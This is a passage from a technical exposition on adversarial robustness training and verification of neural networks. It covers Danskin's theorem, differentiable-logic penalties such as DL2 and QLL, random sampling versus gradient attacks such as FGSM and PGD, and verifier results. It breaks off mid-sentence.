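Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that L is continuous, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* has the highest loss, then

∇V(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, δ*).

The algorithm can find δ*, hold it fixed and compute the weight gradient as in ordinary training. A small change in the weights may move the worst point slightly, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so the movement has a negligible effect on the loss.

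To see what happens at other points, turn two of the numbers in the example network into weights:

m(d) = 1 − a·d − w·relu(d − 0.25) + 8 relu(d − 0.5),

with a = 1 and w = 3. The lowest margin is −0.25, at d = 0.5. The table shows the result of one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size of 1, for four different choices of d.

| Point used | New a | New w | Lowest margin after the step |
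|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (the worst point) | 0.72 | 2.86 | −0.07 |
| d = 1 | 0.85 | 2.89 | −0.15 |
| d = 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.25 |
| d = −1 | 1.12 | 3.00 | −0.31 |

The gradient at d = 1 happens to help, though less than the one at the worst point. At d = 0 the gradient is zero for both weights, so neither changes. The step at d = −1 makes that point safer but worsens the violation. For any d below 0.25, which covers 62.5% of the interval, the ReLU for w is off and its gradient is zero, so training on those points alone would never correct w.

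Even when the search finds a true maximum, Danskin's theorem does not guarantee that a step against the gradient there will lower the maximum loss. If several perturbations tie, a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at another. Suppose the loss is 2u + v at one perturbation and −u + v at another, and the weights u and v are both zero. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls to −0.5, but the second rises to 0.1, so the maximum goes up. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses.

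ReLUs also break the smoothness condition. The worst point in the example is where relu(d − 0.5) switches on. If the threshold 0.5 is also a weight, the lowest margin changes at a rate of −4 as the threshold rises. But the margin's gradient with respect to the threshold is 0 at a fixed point just left of d = 0.5 and −8 at one just right of it, so neither gives the correct rate.

If an attack stops at a point that isn't a maximum, the theorem gives no guarantee about the gradient. The update then reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding points where the loss is high.

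### Penalties that stay informative when the property holds

DL2's penalty for a negative margin is max(−m, 0). Like the Gödel loss, it has zero slope where the property holds, which is 93.75% of the interval in the one-input example. If the penalty is −m instead, its slope at d = 0 is 1, so the attack moves right, towards the violation. Negative values then mean that the property holds, and lower values mean that it holds by a larger margin.

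Quantitative linear logic (QLL), which Capucci and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues presented in 2026, uses penalties of this kind. "And" becomes the soft maximum of two penalties, and "or" becomes a soft minimum:

- A and B: (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- A or B: −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

With penalties of 0.5 and 0.1 and p = 5, the "and" comes to 0.53, and the larger violation gets 88% of the gradient. An ordinary maximum would give it the whole gradient. Designers of differentiable logics want an improvement in either part to improve the whole, a property they call shadow-lifting. A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas, which Affeldt and colleagues discuss, shows that no connective with this property can satisfy both of two standard laws of logic, that "A and A" equals A and that the grouping of terms doesn't matter. QLL doesn't satisfy the first law, because "A and A" has a penalty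 (log 2)/p higher than A, though this difference shrinks toward zero as p grows.

This difference can change the verdict when p is small. If two conditions each have a penalty of −0.1, both hold, but at p = 1 their "and" has a penalty of 0.59, which indicates a violation. The error is more dangerous with "or", because two violated conditions with penalties of 0.1 each give −0.59, which wrongly indicates that the "or" holds.

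Capucci and colleagues also prove that every value of a QLL loss has a logical meaning. They define the degree of satisfaction as e^(−loss) and show that it equals the degree to which the property can be proved in their calculus. The corresponding theorem for DL2 gives a logical meaning only to a loss of exactly zero ("true"), which training rarely reaches. But the QLL theorem applies to one input at a time. The logic doesn't include the "for every" over a continuous region, so PGD still has to search for the worst input.

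Flinkow and colleagues tested whether training with the new penalties produces networks that Marabou can verify. They compared QLL with DL2, several fuzzy logics and STL. STL is a logic for signals that change over time, and its penalties can also go below zero. The table gives the share of test cases proved, averaged over five training runs, with p = 5 for QLL.

| Property and data | Ordinary training | DL2 | STL | QLL |
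|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class keeps the highest score (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct class stays above a threshold (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Correct class beats the other group, clothing or footwear (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Exactly one of two opposite faces (dice, ε = 4/255) | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

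The threshold property is a single comparison without "and" or "or", so the connectives can't explain DL2's lower result there. Flinkow and colleagues suspect the vanishing gradients and the range of the penalty. The first property joins several comparisons with "and", and STL scored zero on it even though its penalties are also informative, so the connectives seem to matter there. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of the connectives from that of the penalties.

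QLL's advantage is also less certain than it looks from the averages. Its average of 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and Marabou left another 30.0% of cases undecided after 30 seconds. The dice test set has only 68 images, and the results for QLL and STL on it overlap widely. Accuracy was usually a little lower than with ordinary training, for example 96.1% instead of 97.6% for the first property. Flinkow and colleagues used very small networks to keep verification feasible and call the experiments purely demonstrative.

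The clearest gain may be in the attack itself. For the networks trained with DL2 to separate clothing from footwear, 99.8% of test images withstood PGD on the DL2 penalty, but only 61.8% withstood PGD on the QLL penalty, and Marabou proved the property for 31.0%. For the networks trained with QLL at p = 1, 99.4% withstood the attack and Marabou proved the property for 97.4%, so the attack result was much closer to the proved rate.

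### Regions other than balls around data points

A single-radius ball suits images, where all pixels have the same scale. A controller's inputs can be speeds, angles and positions, each with its own sensible range, so a hyper-rectangle often fits better. PGD needs only small changes to search a hyper-rectangle. It clips each coordinate to its own limits and can take larger steps where the box is wider.

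Flinkow and colleagues tested this on a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone should descend along the line y = −x. A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units receives six measurements of its motion and position, and sets the position of its centre of mass to a value between 0.181 and 0.193. They trained a separate network for each of four properties:

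1. Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches the drone up.
4. Close to the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

| Property | Random points passed, ordinary training | PGD points passed, ordinary training | PGD points passed, DL2 | Typical output error, DL2 |
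|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.88% | 34.38% | 98.44% | 0.00066 |
| 2 | 23.44% | 0.00% | 95.31% | 0.00104 |
| 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 95.31% | 0.00123 |
| 4 | 57.81% | 0.00% | 71.88% | 0.00185 |

After training with DL2, all random points passed for all four properties. The last column gives the root mean square error, which was 0.00036 with ordinary training, or 3% of the output range, and grew to 15% for property 4. All the pass rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test used 64 inputs, so small differences mean little. The results come from attacks and random points, so they don't prove that any of the properties holds.

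Hyper-rectangles can't express every condition. The drone's original specification set height limits that depended on its horizontal position, which produces a region with a sloping edge. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points, would often be more precise, but the computation it requires grows as n^(k/2) for n points in k dimensions. For seven points in 30 dimensions, n^(k/2) is about 5 × 10^12.

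Text raises a different problem because a language system first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a classifier then works on. Most points near an embedded sentence don't correspond to any sentence, whereas every point near an image is another image. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured the consequences with 3,400 ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. They reduced each sentence to 30 numbers, drew a region around it, and used the verifier ERAN to try to prove that the classifier recognised the question throughout the region. They then generated 144,500 variants of the sentences, with typing errors or changed words, and counted how many fell inside the regions.

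| Region around each sentence | Regions proved safe | Variants inside the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain very few of the variants. For a second data set of medical questions, ERAN proved 97.86% of the small cubes safe, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. A guarantee for such a cube covers infinitely many points, but the original sentence may be the only sentence among them.

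To build the boxes in the last row, Casadio and colleagues embedded each sentence and altered versions of it, rotated the axes to fit the data more tightly, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings. These boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contain more of the variants, partly because the test sentences include the same kinds of word changes that shaped the boxes. The boxes were also easier to verify. Marabou proved 11.69% of them safe, compared with 1.79% of the larger cubes. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, so it can fail to verify regions that are safe.

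All these figures are for a classifier without robustness training. When Casadio and colleagues ran PGD training inside boxes built from altered sentences, the networks were generally easier to verify than those trained on cubes or with data augmentation.

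## How much of the perturbation space does uniform random sampling reach?

The simplest way to choose points in a region is to draw them uniformly at random. For a cube-shaped perturbation set, the algorithm picks each coordinate of δ independently, with every value between −ε and ε equally likely. It runs the network but needs no gradients. Its chance of finding a violation depends on what fraction of the perturbation set the violations fill.

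### How many draws it takes to hit a violation

Let p be the share of the volume that the violations fill. One draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. To find a violation with confidence 1 − b, this probability must be at most b, which gives

n ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − p).

In the one-input network, the violations lie between d = 0.4375 and d = 0.5625. This range has length 0.125 in an interval of length 2, so p = 0.0625. The formula gives 46.4 draws for 95% confidence, so 47 are enough. For 99% confidence, 72 are enough.

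When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of hitting the violating region at least once. If the region fills one millionth of the volume, that is about 3 million draws.

The number of inputs affects the required number of draws only through p, which can rise or fall as inputs are added. For instance, a network could combine ten copies of the example, each with its own coordinate, and use the highest of the ten margins as the overall margin. (A ReLU network can compute this, because max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a).) A violation then requires all ten coordinates to fall in their intervals at once, so p is 0.0625^10 = 2^−40, or about 9 × 10^−13. Finding one with 95% confidence takes 3.3 trillion draws. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, report an average of 0.003 seconds per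 sample for large image classifiers. At that rate, the draws would take over 300 years.

If the overall margin is instead the lowest of the ten, a single coordinate in its interval is enough, so p rises to 1 − 0.9375^10, or 48%, and five draws give 95% confidence. Both networks have ten inputs and the same lowest margin, −0.25, but random sampling fails on the first because many coordinates must take suitable values in the same draw.

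### A linear network with equal weights

Cooperation between coordinates is easiest to calculate for a linear margin,

m(δ) = m₀ − (w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ),

where all the weights have the same size c but may differ in sign. The worst perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which lowers the margin by ncε. In a random draw most of the changes cancel. Each δᵢ has a mean of zero and a variance of ε²/3, so the total change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of cε√(n/3). The ratio of the two is

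ncε / (cε√(n/3)) = √(3n).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the worst perturbation lies √(3 × 3,072) = 96 standard deviations from a typical random one. For MNIST the figure is 48.5. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation has the same sign as the worst one in about 1,536 of the 3,072 coordinates, with a standard deviation of about 28.

Perturbations other than the worst one can also be violations. The next table covers 3,072-input networks that a perfectly aimed perturbation can fool using only part of the allowed ε. The probabilities use the normal approximation.

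| Share of ε that a perfect aim needs | Distance in standard deviations | Violating share p | Draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 17% | 17 |
| 2% | 1.92 | 2.7% | 108 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 8 × 10^−7 | 3.8 million |
| 10% | 9.6 | 4 × 10^−22 | 7.5 × 10^21 |

Random sampling works well if the image is very close to the decision boundary, but almost always fails once the image is slightly farther away. Drawing more samples and keeping the worst one improves the result only slowly. On average, the worst of ten draws lowers the margin by 1.6% of the largest possible drop, and the worst of a million lowers it by about 5%.

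The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. In general it is √3 · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is √3 for any number of inputs, and random draws do well. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a result of this form for uniform noise in a cube. The radius at which the network misclassifies a small fixed share of random points is larger than the smallest radius at which a violation exists, by a factor proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The value of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √n for equal weights and about 0.8√n for weights that point in a random direction.

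### Random and worst-case noise on real networks

The boundary between two classes can be nearly flat close to an image, even though image classifiers are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the square-root rule still holds if the boundary curves little enough. If the shortest perturbation that changes the class has Euclidean length r, a perturbation in a random direction needs a length of roughly √d · r to change it, where d is the number of inputs. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is close to 400.

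The paper also studies a mixture of random and worst-case noise, in which m directions are chosen at random and a search finds the shortest successful perturbation that combines them. The required length falls to about √(d/m) · r, so when m is 1% of d, the search succeeds at about 10r. Adding a little optimisation to random sampling therefore finds much of what random sampling alone misses.

The measurements fit this prediction closely. On LeNet and two VGG networks, the measured length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, for subspaces ranging from all the dimensions down to 1% of them. The averages don't include completely random noise (m = 1), for which the theoretical bounds are much wider.

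Franceschi and colleagues tested that case directly with uniform noise. For each image, they searched for the radius at which the network misclassified 1.5% of random points. A single constant fitted on a linear MNIST classifier also predicted this radius accurately for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs. For noise in a cube, they estimate this radius at about 0.41√d times the worst-case radius, or roughly 158 times for an image with 150,528 inputs. The true factor may be higher, because the worst-case radius for VGG-19 came from an attack that can miss closer misclassified points. They also found that rounding the pixel values heavily, for example to 3 bits, left VGG-19's answer unchanged for most photographs.

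### Random tests and proofs in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues

The gap that Casadio and colleagues found between random tests and proofs for standard robustness also appears for classification robustness. With ε = 0.1, over 98% of the random points passed for strong classification robustness, compared with 100% for standard robustness. On the baseline networks, Marabou proved either property for very few of the 200 test images from each data set:

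| Property | Proved for clothing images | Proved for traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5% (3 images) | 0.5% (1 image) |
| Standard robustness | 0.5% (1 image) | 0.0% |

The networks in the random tests had a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, which Casadio and colleagues cut to 30 for the proofs to make verification with Marabou easier. The two classification properties also differ slightly. The percentages therefore don't measure the gap between random testing and proof on any single network. That gap can be measured on the Gödel-logic networks described earlier, where 95.3% of random points passed and Marabou couldn't prove the property for any of the images it checked.

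Such figures are compatible. If violations fill 1% of the cube around every image, 99% of random points pass even though no image is robust. Casadio and colleagues concluded that random sampling misses the trickier violations in large search spaces, and they left constraint accuracy out of their detailed comparisons.

Random sampling can still find more violations than a gradient attack that has no gradient to follow. On the Gödel-logic networks, PGD on the training loss found violations for only 5.3% of images, while 4.7% of random points failed. If those failures were spread evenly over the images, 63 draws per image would have found a violation for about 95% of images. If they were concentrated around a few images, extra draws would have helped much less.

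### Training on random draws

For data augmentation, Casadio and colleagues made the two extra copies of each training image either by sampling uniformly from the cube or by using FGSM. On the small networks, both versions left the network less robust to PGD than the baseline. Ordinary accuracy did not fall, and with uniform sampling it rose from 88.2% to 88.6% for clothing and from 92.4% to 92.8% for traffic signs.

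In the linear model with 784 inputs, the worse of two random draws lowers the margin by an average of only 1.2% of the largest possible drop. But this poor reach can't fully explain the result, because the FGSM copies failed too. Network size seems to matter, since data augmentation did improve robustness over the baseline when Casadio and colleagues repeated the clothing experiment with an 18-layer convolutional network. It still improved robustness less than training with constraint penalties, which used PGD to choose the points.

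*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a much larger comparison of 229 models, trained on seven data sets with 13 training methods. It measures both robustness to attacks and probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the network still gives the right answer after a random perturbation. Constraint accuracy estimates the average of this probability when the perturbations are uniform and the property is classification robustness. In most cases, training on attacks improved both kinds of robustness, and often improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Compared with training on attacks, training aimed at random perturbations kept ordinary accuracy higher and generalised better to new images, but left the networks less robust to attacks.

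The linear model suggests why training on worst-case perturbations also protects against random ones, but not the reverse. A margin of five standard deviations fails for about one random draw in 3.5 million, so once a network has that margin, training on random draws gives it almost nothing to correct. With 3,072 inputs, however, the worst perturbation can overcome that margin with only 5.2% of ε. A margin large enough for the worst perturbation also protects against every random draw.

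Some methods give more weight to the worst random draws. *PRBench* includes one that uses the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst share of the perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all, and presents a training algorithm that can be set anywhere between the average and the worst case. The one-input network shows how much the setting matters, again with the negative margin as the penalty:

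| Part of the interval averaged | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| All of it | −1.08 |
| Worst 25% | −0.25 |
| Worst 6.25% | 0.125 |
| Worst point only | 0.25 |

Averaging over the worst quarter still gives a negative penalty, as if the network were safe. The violation shows up only when averaging over a small share, and this requires many draws because most fall outside that share.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, found a guarantee that connects the average loss to probabilistic robustness. They state it in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to

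probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss) / (lowest loss at any misclassified point).

A misclassified point gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the denominator is at least log 2, or 0.69. With uniform draws in the one-input network, the average loss is about 0.33 and the bound is 53%, well below the true value of 93.75%. Training can raise the bound by lowering the average loss. Their training method draws adversarial examples and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. That makes sense when the goal is a high probability of success, but it is the opposite of the inner maximisation, which looks for the highest loss.

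### What random draws can prove

A robustness property must hold for every point in the perturbation space, so a single sampled violation disproves it. *PEREGRiNN* (2020), an exact verifier, therefore starts by sampling points uniformly and stops immediately if any of them violates the property.

If none of n draws is a violation, the hit formula gives an upper limit on p. With 95% confidence, p is below about 3/n, so after 1,000 clean draws the limit is 0.3% of the perturbation set. Robustness means that m(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ in S. This is true exactly when p = 0, because a ReLU network's margin is continuous and any violation therefore has other violations around it. More clean draws lower the upper limit on p but never bring it to zero, so they can't prove robustness.

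A limit on the slope would, in principle, let random sampling rule out violations of a given depth. Suppose the margin changes by at most 4 times the largest change in any coordinate, as in the one-input network, and ε = 1. If the margin falls to −0.25 at some point, it stays negative at all points less than 0.0625 away in every coordinate. Even if that point is in a corner of the cube, the violations fill at least 1/32 of the range in each coordinate. With one input, 95 draws that find no violation rule out one this deep with 95% confidence. With 784 inputs, the violations are guaranteed to fill only 32^−784, or 2^−3920, of the cube, and no feasible number of draws is enough.

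Much of the research on random sampling therefore aims to bound the probability of a violation. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that this kind of guarantee is more sensible for a neural network anyway, because training is random and a failure that occurs only at very unlikely inputs may not matter. Since estimating the probability of a rare failure can take impractically many samples, they propose combining sampling with symbolic analysis of the network. Their argument applies better to sensor noise than to an attacker, who can deliberately search for unlikely inputs.

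**Scenario optimisation** can give such a guarantee. It requires a constraint to hold at N random samples instead of with probability at least 1 − Δ. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) applies the method to networks and shows that, if N is large enough, the result bounds probabilistic robustness with high confidence.

The simplest version has one unknown, a number t that the margin must not fall below. The best t for the samples is their lowest margin. More than a share Δ of the perturbation set can have margins below t only if all N draws missed the Δ of the set with the lowest margins. That happens with probability (1 − Δ)^N, so the required number of samples is again ln(β) / ln(1 − Δ), where β is the accepted risk of a wrong guarantee. For Δ = 0.1% and β = one in a million, it is 13,809, whatever the size of the network. *SAVER* (2024), a software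 toolbox for sampling-based verification, also uses a single unknown to set its sample size. In the one-input example, 47 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 6.25% of the interval has a margin below the lowest one sampled. This result does not limit how low the margin is in that part of the interval.

**Statistical verification** tests whether p is below a chosen threshold. Baluta and colleagues calculate that, for a threshold of 10%, estimating p to within 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence takes over 55 million samples. Their tool, PROVERO, first runs tests that need fewer samples and can show whether p is far from the threshold. It tests for smaller gaps only when those results are inconclusive. If p is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to conclude that p is not below the threshold.

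On MNIST networks, PROVERO took an average of 80,424 samples and 30 seconds per image for a threshold of 0.01% and an error of 0.1 percentage points. It also handled five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units, while the verifier ERAN timed out on all five. But ERAN tries to prove that there are no violations, whereas a "yes" from PROVERO with these MNIST settings means, with 99% confidence, that violations fill no more than 0.11% of the set. The ten-coordinate network above would pass easily, since its violating share is a billion times smaller.

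Baluta and colleagues also measured the largest radius at which PROVERO could still certify a violating share of about 0.1%. This radius had an average correlation of 0.86, across the images for each network, with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. The linear model predicts a correlation like this because, for fixed weights, the two radii differ by a constant factor. Random sampling can therefore help rank images by difficulty even when it can't find their nearest violations. Ranking networks this way is riskier because the factor depends on the weights and the correlations were measured within each network, on 25 images. Baluta and colleagues caution that their measure is not the distance to the nearest violation.

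They point out that the violating share is the right quantity for one use, randomised smoothing. This defence adds random noise to the input many times and returns the network's most common answer. A network with a few violations very close to the image can suit this defence better than one whose violations are further away but fill most of the surrounding space.

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample whole inputs, such as images, from the data distribution rather than sampling perturbations. A separate method, which they call a robustness oracle, searches around each input and returns the distance ρ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They pair this distance with the network's confidence κ in its prediction.

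The guarantee covers all combinations of ρ and κ at once, except for confidence levels that are too rare in the sample. If no sampled input has a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, then the probability that a new input with that confidence has a distance below ρ is under a limit set in advance. The guarantee itself holds with a chosen statistical confidence, such as 99%. The proof uses an ε-net (unrelated to the radius ε), which is a finite set with at least one point in every region of a given type whose probability exceeds some minimum. Here the regions are corners of a plane with ρ on one axis and κ on the other, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs or classes.

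The oracle still has to do the difficult search around each sampled image, so the dimension problem remains. If the oracle is an exact verifier, it proves a result for every point in a region around each sampled image, with the usual amount of computation, and only the generalization to new images is probabilistic. Blohm and colleagues also allow attacks as oracles, which makes the method practical for large networks. An attack may overestimate the distance to the nearest violation but never underestimate it, so the guarantee then covers only robustness to that attack.

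## Which perturbations does a gradient-sign attack try?

A single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses these slopes to choose one perturbation, whereas random sampling does not use them. Most other attacks in robustness training repeat the FGSM step or change where it starts.

### Deriving the sign step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss near x as a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for small δ

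L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

The l-infinity ball limits each coordinate separately, so every term can take its highest value at the same time. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches this value at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny slope moves just as far as one with a steep slope.

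For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM always finds the worst perturbation, because the margin is linear and the loss rises whenever the margin falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. They suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for the method to work on them too. At the same ε, FGSM fooled one of their nonlinear networks on 89.4% of MNIST images.

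With three or more classes, FGSM can fail even when every score is linear. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the slopes of all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0 and two wrong classes have scores of −3 + 4d and −1 − 0.9d, with d between −1 and 1. At d = 0 the second wrong class is probable enough to outweigh the first's steeper slope, so FGSM moves to d = −1, where the correct class still wins by 0.1. But at d = 1 the first wrong class has a score of 1, so the model misclassifies the input. Running FGSM once for each wrong class, on the difference between its score and the correct one, avoids this failure when the scores are linear.

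### One corner of the cube

For an image with n pixels, the perturbation set is a cube with 2^n corners, or about 10^236 for an MNIST image. FGSM tries one of them. As Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) note in *Adversarial flows*, the sign step uses the whole allowed change, ε, at once. FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero, so the result can also lie on an edge or face of the cube. Only the clipping that keeps pixel values valid can produce a change strictly between 0 and ε.

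If the loss is linear, some corner of the cube has the highest loss, so skipping the interior does no harm. In a deep network, the highest loss can be anywhere in the cube. In the one-input network, for example, it is at d = 0.5. FGSM can therefore fail because it chooses the wrong corner or because no corner is a violation.

### Random starts and repeated steps

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) added a random step before the gradient step. Its attack, R+FGSM, first moves every coordinate up or down by α at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and moves every coordinate by ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The two moves together never change a coordinate by more than ε.

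With α = ε/2, the value Tramèr and colleagues used on ImageNet, the moves either add up or cancel out. Each coordinate then ends at −ε, 0 or ε, so the random step adds no values in between. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point this out in *Fast Is Better than Free* and start from a uniformly random point η of the cube instead. Their version, FGSM-RS, is

δ = clip(η + α · sign(gradient at x + η)),

where "clip" moves any coordinate outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearer end. They recommend α = 1.25ε. If the sign is positive, the coordinate ends at exactly ε in 62.5% of cases, and otherwise somewhere between 0.25ε and ε.

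PGD applies a smaller step N times and recomputes the gradient each time:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient at x + δ)).

It can start from zero or from a random point. With restarts, it runs from several random points and keeps the worst result.

| Attack | Start | Steps | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | zero | one, of size ε | 1 |
| R+FGSM | α up or down in each coordinate | one, of size ε − α | 1 |
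| FGSM-RS | uniform in the cube | one, of size α | 1 |
| PGD | zero or uniform in the cube | N, of size α | N |
| PGD with R restarts | R uniform points | N from each | N × R |

Updating the weights takes one backward pass in addition to those the attack uses, so single-step training takes two per image and seven-step PGD takes eight, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues train without restarts because each image gets a new random start whenever it comes up again.

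Restarts are more useful in testing. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3, which classified 98.8% of the original test images correctly:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

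FGSM missed violations for at least 6.3% of the images. It did far better against an ordinarily trained network, cutting its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### The attacks on the one-input network

In the one-input network, ε is 1 and the violations lie between d = 0.4375 and d = 0.5625. The slope of the margin at d = 0 is −1, so the loss initially rises as d increases, and FGSM moves to d = 1. The linear approximation predicts a margin of 0 there, but the true margin is 1.75. The loss falls from 0.31 at the starting point to 0.16, and an engineer who relied on this test would call the network safe.

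The direction was correct, but the step was too long. Any step between 0.4375 and 0.5625 would have found a violation. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes the same pattern in image classifiers whose single-step training had collapsed. Small FGSM steps fooled those classifiers more effectively than full steps did.

R+FGSM with α = 0.5 starts at d = −0.5 or d = 0.5. From −0.5 it moves to 0, where the margin is 1. The worst point is 0.5, which is also where a ReLU switches on. Software normally treats a ReLU as off when its input is exactly zero, so the slope there is −4 and the attack moves to d = 1. Both end points are safe, so the attack fails unless it also checks its starting point.

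**FGSM-RS** with a step of 1.25 has three outcomes:

| Random start | Share of starts | End point |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.25 to 1 |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 25% | −0.75 to −0.25 |

Only starts between −0.8125 and −0.6875, which make up 6.25% of the interval, end at a violation. Violations also make up 6.25% of the interval, so FGSM-RS finds one no more often than a single uniform draw, even though it computes a gradient. If the start is already a violation, the step always moves it to a safe point.

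**PGD** starting from d = 0 with a step of 0.25 moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5, the worst point, where the margin is −0.25. The next step takes it to 0.75, where the margin is 0.75 and the slope has changed sign, so it then alternates between 0.5 and 0.75. If the attack returns only its final point, it finds the violation after ten steps but not after seven. It should therefore keep the point with the lowest margin found along the way.

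Even this doesn't always help. From d = 0.1, the same attack moves to 0.35 and then alternates forever between 0.6 and 0.35, where the margins are 0.15 and 0.35, stepping over the violation each time. Half of all uniform starts lead to such a cycle, so ten restarts find a violation with probability 99.9%. With a step shorter than 0.125, the attack finds one from every start, given enough steps.

Shorter steps follow the loss more closely. Weigand and colleagues prove that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the path approaches a curve that raises the loss as fast as possible at a limited speed. But N steps of size α can move a coordinate by at most Nα. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so a pixel can move at most 0.4 and cannot cross its 0.6-wide range.

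Auto-PGD, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far. In the cycle above, halving the step at d = 0.6 leads to 0.475, where the margin is −0.15. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step variant.

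During such a cycle, successive gradients point in opposing directions, so the cosine between them is negative. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded this cosine and the loss over 20 PGD steps on small networks that classify clothing images. Both measurements looked similar across adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. The networks differed more clearly in the step at which the predicted class first changed.

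### Two meanings of coverage

Researchers use "coverage" of the perturbation set in two senses: visiting many parts of the set, or reaching the point with the highest loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the first sense when it criticises FGSM for not exploring enough of the ball. Wong and colleagues also use it when they argue that training examples should span the whole set. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue instead that diversity matters less than finding a corner where the loss is high enough. The next section discusses their evidence, which comes from training.

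The two kinds of coverage can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. For a two-class linear network with 784 inputs and no zero weights, FGSM-RS with a step of 1.25ε always ends in a small cube around the worst corner:

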